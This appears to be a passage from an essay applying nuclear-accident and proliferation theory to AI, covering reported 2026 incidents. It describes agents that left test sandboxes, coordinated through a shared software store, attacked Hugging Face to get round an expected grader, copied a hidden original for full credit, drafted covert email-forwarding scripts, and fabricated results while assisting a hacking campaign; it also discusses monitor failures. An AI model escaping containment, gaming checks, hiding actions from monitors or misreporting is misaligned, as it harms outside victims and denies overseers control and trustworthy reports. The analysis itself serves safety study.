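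How worrying these cases are depends partly on how many more things would have had to go wrong to cause a disaster. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, says that only one or two safeguards failed in most nuclear incidents, so many posed little risk by themselves. Suppose an accidental launch requires five independent safeguards to fail, and each has a 10% chance of failing. At least one will fail about 41% of the time, but all five will fail only once in 100,000, so a very safe system can still have frequent small failures. However, if the rush and confusion of a crisis raise each safeguard's chance of failure to 50%, all five will fail about once in 32.

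Bombers on alert around the time of the Cuban crisis flew some 20 million miles without a reported accident. Still, in Sagan's cases, skilled and disciplined people missed serious dangers and often failed to correct them afterwards, though the cases don't establish how close any of the mistakes came to causing a war.

### Why new nuclear states may do worse

Waltz asks why new nuclear states should have more trouble controlling their weapons than the old ones had. Sagan replies that even as much trouble would be worrying, and he gives five reasons to expect more.

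Some new nuclear states can't afford good safety devices. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors found that Iraq's bomb design used so much uranium that the weapon would always have been close to going off, and one inspector said he wouldn't want to be nearby if it fell off a desk.

Secrecy also undermines safety. Many states have built their weapons covertly, which leaves few outsiders able to check safety or challenge the armed forces' habits. A covert programme can't carry out the full-scale tests that engineers need to develop safe designs. South African engineers decided that their first, untested device fell short of their own safety standards. A government that had stolen a frontier AI model would have a similar reason to keep safety experts away from it.

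New rivals also tend to be neighbours, which leaves their leaders less time to check a warning of attack. American and Soviet leaders had hours when the threat was bombers, and about thirty minutes in the 1960s. Missile submarines off their coasts did not cut this to under ten minutes until the 1970s. Indian and Pakistani leaders had very little time from the start.

A leader who fears being killed in a surprise attack may let subordinates fire without further orders. Saddam Hussein gave senior commanders this authority over biological and chemical weapons during the Gulf War. They were to fire at Israel if they believed that a nuclear weapon had hit Baghdad, and losing contact with the capital could have been enough to convince them. In January 1991 American bombs blew up an Iraqi ammunition bunker so violently that the Soviet Union and Israel both asked Washington whether it had used a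 nuclear weapon. Frightened Iraqi officers could have mistaken the explosion for a nuclear attack.

The last reason is political unrest. Rival troops might fight at a nuclear base, or unpaid workers might damage equipment. In 1992 a programmer at a Lithuanian nuclear power plant reported a computer virus that he had apparently planted himself to earn a bonus. Governments also take risks during unrest that they would normally avoid. In October 1966, during the Cultural Revolution, the head of China's nuclear weapons programme had a missile with a live nuclear warhead fired 800 kilometres across the country because he thought the programme needed a public success to protect it from radicals.

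The argument about warning time follows directly from geography, and delegated authority would be dangerous in any country. The argument about poverty is weaker because a small arsenal has fewer parts to manage. A state that stores its few warheads apart from its missiles has a less complex and less tightly coupled system than the United States had in 1962.

Sagan accepts that the dangers remain largely dormant until a state deploys complete weapons, and he advises the United States and Russia to copy the new nuclear states by keeping small arsenals with the parts stored separately. He also warns that giving a new nuclear state better safety technology could backfire if it makes the government confident enough to keep a large force on high alert. But storing weapons in parts makes them slower to use and perhaps easier to destroy, so a state that fears a surprise attack may refuse to do it.

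Sagan (2001) later applied his theory to India and Pakistan. An accident in March 2022 fits it fairly well. India mistakenly fired a cruise missile that landed more than 100 kilometres inside Pakistan. The missile carried no warhead and killed nobody. Much as Sagan would have predicted, an Indian inquiry blamed three officers for departing from standard procedures, and the air force dismissed them. But Pakistan didn't retaliate, and both governments treated the event as an accident, which is how Waltz expects nuclear states to behave.

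### Waltz's answer

Waltz applies his argument about the other requirements of deterrence to accidents too. He says that every nuclear state so far has kept control of its weapons, however crude, and that later ones have "every incentive" to do the same because an accidental strike could bring retaliation. He also doubts that a civil war would lead to nuclear use, since the rival sides would have no sensible targets.

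The point about civil wars addresses only deliberate use. A fire or gun battle at a nuclear base could cause an accident even if no one meant to use a nuclear weapon.

Waltz's argument about incentives is better, but it assumes that the people handling the weapons share the state's interest and know how to serve it. The officers at Malmstrom had an incentive to make their missiles ready to fire. At Thule nearly everyone wanted to prevent a false alarm, but their precaution could have caused one. A strong incentive makes people look harder for dangers, but it doesn't guarantee they will find them all.

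Knopf (2002), in *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate*, notes that no two nuclear-armed states have fought a full-scale war. Pessimists therefore have to show that this good record was partly luck and explain why it might not last. Their main evidence is near-accidents, but counting them reveals little about how lucky the world was, because nobody knows how likely each one was to cause a nuclear war. With ten serious near-accidents, the world's chance of avoiding nuclear war would have been about 90% if each had a 1% chance of causing one, and about 35% if each had a 10% chance.

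### Whether the theory can be refuted

Critics object that Perrow and Sagan's theory can explain any safety record. An accident confirms it, and if there is none, supporters can say that one is still to come. Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, conclude that the theory doesn't appear to be refutable, partly for this reason. They add that what counts as a normal accident depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the system. The Tampa alarm, for example, looks like a simple operator error if the system is one radar station, but like an unforeseen interaction if the system includes the satellite and the distant command that received the warning.

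They would still teach the theory, because societies go on building dangerous systems as if accidents were always avoidable. That is a good reason for engineers to keep it in mind, but a government can't use it to estimate how much one more nuclear state would add to the risk.

The objection is strongest against the claim that an accident must happen eventually, because no finite period of safety could disprove that claim. A more modest version of the theory is testable. It predicts that complex, tightly coupled systems will have more accidents than simpler or more loosely coupled ones doing similar work. Dulac and colleagues recommend comparing accident rates for the same activity over the same length of time. Researchers could also ask what stopped each near-accident. The case supports high reliability theory if a safeguard worked as designed, but Sagan can fairly call it luck if something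 outside the safety system stopped the accident. The Tampa warning is a case of the second kind, because it ended when no explosion occurred.

Airliners are a difficult case for Perrow because they are complicated and fast, yet extraordinarily safe. This is partly because airlines fly similar aircraft millions of times and investigators study each crash. The MIT Press Reader's *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* argues that experts never fully understand a complex machine, so properties they haven't tested can make their reliability calculations wrong. Long experience with stable designs gives them a chance to discover those properties. Nuclear commands can't learn from repeated wars, but AI developers can learn from accidents that do limited damage, such as those of 2026, provided they report the accidents honestly and don't change their systems faster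 than they come to understand them.

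## Accidents at AI developers and the effect of adding more of them

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, argued that many uses of AI would be prone to the accidents Perrow described, perhaps more so than nuclear power or aviation. The half of his case that is easier to support is that AI systems are complex. He cites estimates that programmers make 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code. An AI model adds a part that nobody can read line by line. Engineers can't prove how the model will behave or test it on every situation it may encounter. When it fails, they may not know whether the cause was the training data, a faulty sensor or tampering. They may also miss near-accidents, because nobody is sure what one would look like.

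Coupling varies more between uses. An AI system that trades shares or defends a network acts too fast for a person to step in, but a judge has time to question a computer's sentencing advice. Maas also thinks competitors may share their lessons in fields like healthcare, where everyone wants the systems to be safe. Neither exception applies in war or cyberattacks, where speed is an advantage and the other side is trying to make the system fail.

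The first exception applies to much of what people do with AI models, such as drafting a letter that they will read before sending. It applies much less well to AI agents, which are models that work through long tasks by themselves, running programs and using websites. The best-documented AI accidents of 2026 involved agents.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran tens of thousands of agents in an isolated environment, without the safeguards in customers' versions. Some of them got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release was responsible for most of this.

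According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, no model has solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. Agents stuck on them looked for other ways to pass. They found they could leave one another messages in a shared store of software that OpenAI had provided for installing ordinary programs. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed there.

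Two staff members of METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then investigated. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers. They didn't submit them because they expected the automatic marker to check how they had got each one. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the marker worked, so that they could get around this check. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built one.

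The start of the incident fits Perrow's idea of interactive complexity quite well. Unsolvable tasks, a shared software store and very persistent agents were fairly harmless on their own, and nobody had planned for the combination. Tight coupling is less evident, because OpenAI had weeks of warning.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI could see | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | Leaders responsible for incidents still didn't grasp the importance of the message board in early July |
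| 27 June | A security alert led staff to the message board and the hacking tests | Staff on call advised that the tests need not stop |
| 5 July | After the software store crashed, staff found that agents had taken control of it | Rebuilt the store, repaired the known flaws and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | Asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
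| 19 July | Another security alert | Stopped the tests, and linked them to Hugging Face on 20 July |

OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, ten days after the break-in began and eight weeks after its staff first saw agents on the internet without permission. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

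Once the break-in started, there was little time to react, because the agents went from obtaining a first secret to running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers in under twelve hours, on a Saturday. But OpenAI could have prevented the attack at any of three earlier points, so Sagan's account of organizations fits the case better than Perrow's. Some people at OpenAI knew about the message board, but those with the authority to act didn't understand what it meant. In early July the staff fixed the part that had broken and went back to work. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) similarly concludes that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them.

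OpenAI has since restricted its research systems' internet access, put several independent barriers around risky tests, and extended automated monitoring of agents' recorded reasoning. Staff should now get an alert within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying. If they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they should pause the work. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, though it reached that conclusion already knowing what to look for.

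### Incidents elsewhere

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during hacking tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the tests back to April, so the earliest intrusion may have gone undisclosed for about three months or more.

Miner (2026), in *"The AI Escaped" Is Four Different Stories*, distinguishes these cases from OpenAI's. OpenAI's agents defeated their containment, whereas the Anthropic cases came from badly configured tests involving an outside evaluator, Irregular. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn't know existed* (2026) explains that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but configuration errors had left them a way onto the real internet. Nobody had made sure that the targets were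 imaginary. The 1962 false alarm over Tampa came from the opposite mistake, in which a simulated attack appeared on equipment used to detect real ones.

Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, counts five cases in July and August at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in which agents being tested reached outsiders' systems. Cross also cites a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorized action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). The rate would probably be quite different with other tasks, but it suggests that the problem doesn't come from one company's carelessness alone.

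The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had also probed American government websites over the summer. In November California sued the company. According to AndreyEx's *Калифорния подала в суд на OpenAI* (2026), a Russian-language account, the state alleges at least 80 episodes in which OpenAI lost control of agents during tests, some involving government systems. The state also accuses OpenAI of ignoring signs of trouble and misleading the public about its safeguards. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, and the state may define an episode differently from OpenAI.

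### Whether developers learn

Waltz would expect AI companies to learn from these accidents, because no company wants its software to attack other organisations. Anthropic's disclosure came so soon after OpenAI's that OpenAI's may have led Anthropic to check its own records. According to TechRadar, the companies found these weaknesses in tests, before criminals were widely using the same techniques.

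In September, soon after the new controls were introduced, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop it (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). This was more than a hundred times faster than in July, when OpenAI stopped its tests nearly twelve days after agents reached the internet. It was still slower than the new targets suggest, which allow about an hour for an alert and a decision once a monitor has found something. Containment had also failed again within a month of the August report.

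OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models for 11 days and had teams of agents try to break out. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, agents escaped their test environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses before it resumed training on 1 October. It is much better to find such weaknesses in a deliberate search than to learn of them from a victim. But OpenAI claimed only that it had found no route agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

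The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the outside groups METR and Redwood had found several new weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

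OpenAI disclosed another case on 18 November, a few weeks after it happened. An agent wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, but never ran them. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. If so, a safety measure created a new danger, as Sagan found with nuclear weapons and Maas predicted for AI.

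These cases don't show whether accidents are becoming rarer. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report from September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes. Such totals may grow because agents misbehave more often, because there are more agents, or because people are looking harder. A fair test would compare incidents per million hours of agents' work before and after a change in the controls, using the same monitors throughout.

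Outside investigations are also much weaker than those that helped make flying safe. METR's and Redwood's investigators had six days at OpenAI. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, excluded its own repairs from the investigation, and could remove non-public information from their report. Wijk and colleagues say the report lost nothing important to their conclusions except where noted, but they also acknowledge that in some editing decisions they considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators.

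One reader replying to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong called for access and independence like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. METR itself wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the companies' findings, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

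Learning from accidents also requires small ones to come before large ones. One of the investigators, writing personally in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. Maas had a similar worry in 2018. The worry seems too gloomy so far, since there have been several more warnings since July, but it could be right about a later model that is better at hiding what it does.

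### Agents that act without orders

Governments guard against unauthorized nuclear launches by vetting the people with access to the weapons and requiring two of them to act together. An AI agent can carry out an unauthorized attack even if nobody at the company is disloyal or careless with a password, so these precautions don't address the main danger.

Developers face their own version of the always/never dilemma. They want agents that always keep trying when a task is hard but never exceed their permissions. OpenAI found that agents became more likely to join the message board as their tasks got harder and as they had longer to reason. Training had also rewarded some of this behaviour. In one exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program found a way to copy the hidden original instead and received full credit. Developers can't simply train away persistence, because customers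 pay for it.

The harm so far is tiny compared with that of a nuclear explosion. The agents took four private collections of code and some internal data from Hugging Face, and both companies shut them out and rebuilt, whereas a ballistic missile can't be recalled in flight. But AI developers have had several unauthorized intrusions in a single year, while no unauthorized nuclear launch is publicly known. The comparison would be much closer if governments gave agents control of weapons or used them to attack power grids.

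### What more programmes add

A grave accident here means one that kills many people or starts a war. None of the 2026 incidents came close to this, so they can't be used to estimate how often grave accidents would happen. The rates below are invented and only illustrate how the number of programmes affects the total risk.

If each of *n* programmes has the same yearly chance *p* of a grave accident, and the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one in *t* years is

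1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nt*)

If each programme has a 1% chance of a grave accident each year, two programmes have about a 33% chance of at least one in 20 years, and six have about a 70% chance. The table gives results under different assumptions about the other four programmes.

| Invented assumption | Chance of at least one grave accident in 20 years |
|---|---:|
| Two programmes at 1% a year | 33% |
| Six at 1% | 70% |
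| Two at 1% and four newcomers at 3% | 94% |
| The same, but the newcomers improve to 1% after five years | 80% |
| Six at 0.5%, because they share lessons | 45% |
| Six at 2%, because competition makes them all hurry | 91% |

Shared learning helps a lot, but for six programmes to be as safe as two with a 1% risk each, it would have to cut each programme's risk to about a third of 1%. The programmes would also have to share their mistakes with competitors, and Maas notes that a developer may fear giving away how its system works. This fear would presumably be stronger among rival states. The newcomers' early years also matter, much as Horowitz found with new nuclear states, but the model in the fourth row assumes that newcomers improve.

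Shared faults also change the result. Suppose half of each programme's 1% risk comes from a shared fault that causes accidents at all six in the same year. The chance of at least one grave accident falls from 70% to about 50%, because accidents now tend to happen together. But there is about a 10% chance that all six programmes have an accident in the same year, which would be practically impossible if the accidents were independent. The expected number of accidents stays at 1.2.

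Such faults are likely in software. OpenAI's agents found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much of the web relies on and that many developers could have been using. Maas recommends using a variety of AI designs so that one fault can't make them all fail. Theft adds holders of AI without adding variety, because copies of a stolen model would have the same weaknesses as the original.

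### The safety of a stolen model

A state that steals a model may get a much less safe version of it, because many safeguards are not in the weights. After the July incident, OpenAI repeated its hacking test with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. In preliminary results, these additions could reduce the model's tendency to attack systems outside its task more than a hundredfold. Some of this protection is just written instructions, which a competent thief could replace with its own if it knew how much they mattered.

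The thief might also choose a badly behaved model. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that models still in development may not have finished their safety training, and a spy inside a company's research systems could well take the most capable one. Suppose a state had copied the research model behind the Hugging Face attack in June. OpenAI stopped all work with that model on 25 July and locked its weights away. The thief would have received no warning or fixes, and because OpenAI hasn't published the model, might not have realized that the news reports were about the model it had copied.

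Secrecy makes an accident harder to discover and explain. OpenAI confirmed its part in the July attack by comparing evidence with the victim, which a state with a secret programme could not do without confessing. If the victim's government traced the intrusion to a hostile state, it would have little reason to believe that nobody had ordered the attack. India could tell Pakistan that its missile launch in 2022 had been a mistake, but a state that denies having the model can't say that its agents have got loose.

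A state that steals a model for modest aims could still be safer than the developer. OpenAI's accident happened among tens of thousands of agents working for long periods on very hard tasks. A state with one server could run only a small fraction as many. If it used the model to translate intercepted messages, on computers with no outside connection, a misbehaving agent could do little damage. The state would also avoid the training in which OpenAI's models learned to cheat. Because it started later, it could read what OpenAI and METR have published and adopt the same controls without first having an accident itself.

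Most of these advantages disappear if the state wants the model for hacking, which is also the use for which theft saves it the most time. Hacking agents need access to other people's computers, and their operators have to undo any training that makes the model refuse to break in. If such an agent attacked the wrong country's network, the agent's monitors might detect nothing unusual, because breaking into networks is what its owners had built it to do.

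## Reckless states, criminals and terrorists

So far the people holding a dangerous technology have mostly wanted to avoid a disaster, but others might want to cause one. Many people fear nuclear proliferation because they expect a tyrant or a terrorist to eventually get a bomb and use it. Waltz thought this fear was badly exaggerated when it was about states. His reasons apply less well to a stolen AI model, and hardly at all to people who have no country to lose.

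### Waltz on erratic rulers

Waltz concludes that Idi Amin and Muammar Qaddafi of Libya, despite their wild talk, became careful when an enemy threatened their hold on power. In 1981 they were the standard examples of rulers nobody could trust with a bomb. Amin had backed down when British troops seemed likely to come. In July 1977 Libya and Egypt raided each other, and Egypt launched two large air strikes on a Libyan airbase. Qaddafi kept the fighting limited and accepted mediation by other Arab leaders.

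Waltz makes the same argument about Israel's neighbours. More than a quarter of Egypt's people lived in four cities, and more than a quarter of Syria's in three. He asks what government would risk losing them to destroy Israel. Arab states had not made an all-out effort to do so even before Israel could reply with nuclear weapons, so he sees no reason to expect them to risk more afterwards. He therefore attributes such fears to prejudice. Revolutionary governments don't worry him much either. The Soviet Union and China were radical at home, but competition with other states soon made their foreign policies more ordinary.

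Waltz's two rulers are weaker examples than he suggests. In October 1978 Amin's troops invaded Tanzania, whose army drove him from power the following April. In 1988 a bomb destroyed an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. A Scottish court later convicted a Libyan intelligence officer, and Libya accepted responsibility in 2003. Amin apparently misjudged the consequences of his invasion, while the Lockerbie bombers tried to escape punishment by hiding who they were. Waltz could answer that neither case involved the near-certain loss of a capital city.

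Sagan worries more about governments that fear a coup than about mad rulers. These governments shape defence policy to protect themselves and promote officers for loyalty instead of competence. Even a sane ruler in this position can be very sensitive to the risk of losing office and still take large risks with the country's safety.

### Blunders, gambles and groups with no territory

Some states start disastrous wars because they misjudge the cost, while others accept the cost and fight anyway. Waltz gives an example of each. Britain and France blundered into the Crimean War in 1854 with little information, expecting an easy victory. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 although it could win only if several unlikely things happened. Nuclear weapons should prevent blunders like the Crimean one, because nobody can overlook the prospect of losing several cities, but they are less reliable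 against a government that knows its odds are poor and gambles anyway.

Waltz attributes the carelessness of 1854 to states taking less care when they expect to lose little in a war. By the same reasoning, a ruler who would be extremely cautious with a nuclear weapon might be careless with a stolen AI model. The ruler would lose little by hacking a neighbour's banks, and the neighbour is unlikely to retaliate with anything comparable to a nuclear attack. A sane ruler who weighs the consequences could therefore still do this often.

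Blackmail may also be easier with AI. Waltz thinks nuclear blackmail rarely works because the threat is too terrible to believe. If an Arab state threatened to destroy Tel Aviv unless Israel left the West Bank, nobody would expect it to accept the consequences of doing so. Criminals who lock a hospital's computers and demand money make a much smaller threat, which they can carry out from another country at little risk to themselves.

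These criminals have no territory to bomb, but most want to stay free and spend the money. The threat of prison can deter them if the police can find them and the government where they live will hand them over. Terrorists who are willing to die are much harder to deter. A victim can threaten whoever shelters them, but that threat may also fail. In 2001 the Taliban refused to surrender Osama bin Laden, and the United States overthrew them.

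In his 1981 paper, Waltz mentions terrorists mainly to argue that if a gang could hide a nuclear bomb, as everyone seemed to believe, then a government could hide one from a first strike. His point about survival is fair, but his theory relies on the threat of retaliation, which doesn't work against a group that can hide its weapon and has no cities to strike. Nuclear weapons have stayed out of such groups' hands partly because they are so hard to make and obtain, whereas a frontier model is a file that can be copied.

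### Passing a stolen model on

A state that gives terrorists a nuclear bomb has one bomb fewer and risks having investigators trace the nuclear material back to its source. A state that gives them a copy of a stolen AI model still has the model. Investigators who seize the copy may learn from the weights which company trained the model, but not who stole it or passed it on.

A summary in Stanford FSI's *Arms Control* lists terrorism among the dangers that pessimists expect from nuclear weapons in South Asia. A stolen AI model could reach terrorists or criminals even if the state holding it doesn't intend to share it, because an official could be disloyal or careless. An engineer at a ministry could sell a drive containing the weights, or criminals could break into a badly guarded server. The ministry might never find out, since it would still have its own copy.

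Suppose five states have each stolen a copy of the same model, and each has a 10% chance of leaking it in any year. The chance of at least one leak in the first year is 41%. A leak matters most while the model is still better than anything people can download for free. If open models take six months to catch up, the chance of a leak in that time is about 23%. These numbers are invented, but they show how more thieves make a leak more likely, even if all of them are governments that intend to keep the model to themselves.

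A leaked AI model takes less support to use than a nuclear weapon. A group with a bomb has to move it, guard it, keep it working and get it to the target, and every extra person who helps may reveal the plan. A few people with one server could run a leaked model. They would still need skill to do serious damage, and how much of that skill the model can supply is disputed.

### Knowing whom to punish

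Waltz thought no government would fire a nuclear weapon anonymously, because it could never be sure of staying unidentified. This is reasonable for nuclear weapons, since there are fewer than a dozen suspects. The argument is weaker for AI-assisted cyberattacks, because hackers can work through computers in several other countries and the list of suspects grows with every copy of the model.

Suppose every actor with the model seems equally likely to have carried out an attack, and investigators then find evidence that is ten times more likely if a particular suspect did it than if someone else did. They can be 91% sure it was the suspect if two actors had the model, but only 34% sure if twenty did, and few governments would bomb a country with that much doubt.

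Punishing the likeliest suspect anyway can weaken deterrence. Let *a* be the chance that a state suffers punishment if it attacks, and *b* the chance that it suffers the same punishment for somebody else's attack. With *D* as the damage and *G* as the gain from attacking, the threat deters the state only when

(*a* − *b*) × *D* > *G*

If *D* is 100, *a* is 60% and *b* is 10%, attacking adds 50 to the punishment the state expects, which outweighs a gain of 30. If *b* rises to 40%, attacking adds only 20, which is less than the gain, so the state does better by attacking.

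This complicates Waltz's argument that a nuclear Libya would have to behave itself because others might blame it for an anonymous attack. The risk of false blame gives Libya a reason to look harmless or to avoid getting the weapon. But if Libya expects to be blamed whatever it does, it has less reason to hold back. A government that secretly steals a model can't easily reduce suspicion by showing that it uses the model responsibly.

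### What one group of hackers gained

In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic describes a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

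The operators mostly used standard, freely available hacking tools, so the AI gave them speed and labour more than new kinds of attack. Claude also exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its output.

Anthropic concludes that less experienced groups with fewer resources could now carry out large attacks of this sort. That may be true, but this campaign is weak evidence for it, because Anthropic describes the operators as well-resourced and professionally organized. The company also sees only how people use Claude, and its public report doesn't include the evidence that China was responsible.

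Still, the findings are now old for this technology. Anthropic said in its summary of the campaign that tests had shown AI's cyber abilities doubling in six months. Newer models may need less checking, which would help inexperienced users most because they are the least able to spot an invented result.

Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025 because the hackers were using its service. Over ten days it traced and banned their accounts and warned the victims. If the hackers had run a stolen copy of the model, Anthropic could not have monitored them, and the victims would have had to find the break-ins themselves.

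### What novices gained in a laboratory

Biological weapons are a harder case, because a single successful attack could kill far more people than a cyberattack. The best public experiment is reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks representing the work of making a virus. Half had only the internet, while the other half also had the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

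AI made no significant difference on the main measure, which was completing three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). People with AI got further through most of the intermediate steps. In a later analysis of all the tasks, AI made success on a typical one an estimated 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range was wide, from 0.74 to 2.62 times. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, and those using AI thought it less helpful by the end than they had near the start.

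This is reassuring about complete beginners in mid-2025, but so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed an important effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials in secret, so the results don't show that even those who succeeded could have made a weapon.

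Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. A trained biologist may know which questions to ask and recognize a wrong answer, so a stolen model could help a state's scientists more than it would help a novice. Some terrorist groups have had trained scientists too. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, recruited several, but its attempts to make biological weapons failed.

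Like any laboratory experiment, the trial also can't measure how many more people would try. If AI raised the chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 1.4 in 1,000 and led ten times as many people to try, the expected number of successes would rise fourteenfold. Most of that increase would come from the extra attempts.

Developers had sounded more worried about novices than the trial suggests they needed to be. Early in 2025 OpenAI wrote that several of its tests showed its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) cites this as a reason to start preparing. OpenAI's tests measured how well the models answered questions, whereas the trial measured how much they helped beginners work with living cells. Both predate the current models, so neither is a good guide to what a model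 stolen today could do.

### Cheaper training

A group may eventually get a dangerous capability without stealing anything. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper and more efficient computing. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model of any given ability. The performance effect is that the biggest spenders can train better models than before, so they can stay ahead while older capabilities spread.

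Kembery cites a thousandfold fall in cost every five years. At that rate, training a model as good as the best of 2024 would cost about as much in 2029 as a family car. The table shows the same rate of decline for an ability that costs $100 million when a developer first achieves it.

| Training budget | Years until the budget is enough |
|---:|---:|
| $100 million | 0 |
| $10 million | 1.7 |
| $1 million | 3.3 |
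| $100,000 | 5 |

After five years, a developer that still spends $100 million gets what $100 billion would have bought at the start. That is comforting for a government that wants its companies to stay ahead of a rival's. It is much less comforting about terrorism, because a model that is good enough to help with an attack stays good enough, however far ahead the leaders are. The leaders' advantage helps against terrorism only if someone uses it to spot dangers early and build defences.

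The trend may not last, and training a model also takes data and skill. But Kembery points out that rules aimed at models trained with huge amounts of compute would miss a small model that had become just as dangerous.

### Keeping AI from spreading, or preparing for it

If deterrence can't restrain terrorists, the obvious alternative is to deny them the means to attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose keeping dangerous capabilities away from rogue actors altogether. Governments would track advanced AI chips, developers would lock up model weights, and safeguards would stop models from helping with attacks. This proposal is separate from MAIM, which concerns rival states.

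Toner, an AI policy researcher, accepts most of the reasoning for AI nonproliferation. She agrees that AI could make it much easier to attack power grids or release new pathogens, that some people would try, and that one successful attack could be catastrophic. But she thinks permanent nonproliferation would fail, and that attempting it would require very intrusive surveillance.

Her argument depends on whether a policy targets the frontier or a fixed level of ability. Limiting who can build the largest data centres is realistic, because a frontier model may need hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, but it is unrealistic to stop everyone from ever reaching a particular level, because that level keeps getting cheaper to reach. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium each year. Inspectors could watch enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would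 have to watch anyone with enough soil.

Nuclear controls took great effort even without this problem. They required an inspection agency, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They were still somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks useful applications along with harmful ones.

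Toner would rather use the delay before a capability spreads, which she calls an "adaptation buffer". Once the most advanced models can do something dangerous, governments know roughly what criminals will be able to do later. They can use the time to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, watch for outbreaks, and help water and electricity companies secure their systems. These measures are what Waltz calls defence rather than deterrence, so they can work against an attacker nobody can identify.

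Relying on defences works only if they arrive in time. Open models are only about six months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities, and many utilities take years to replace old software. Toner admits that very fast progress could overwhelm this approach, and that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. Vaccines also take time to develop and distribute. Someone who thinks a single engineered disease could kill millions will reasonably want stricter controls on biology than on hacking, at least until better defences exist.

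The two sides disagree less about current policy than their arguments suggest. Toner supports limited efforts to slow the spread, including keeping the newest models private. She finds that many people who call for nonproliferation, when pressed, want to delay open releases by a year or two and stop China from stealing American models. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang seem to want to deny access for much longer, so her objection applies to them more than to most other supporters of nonproliferation.

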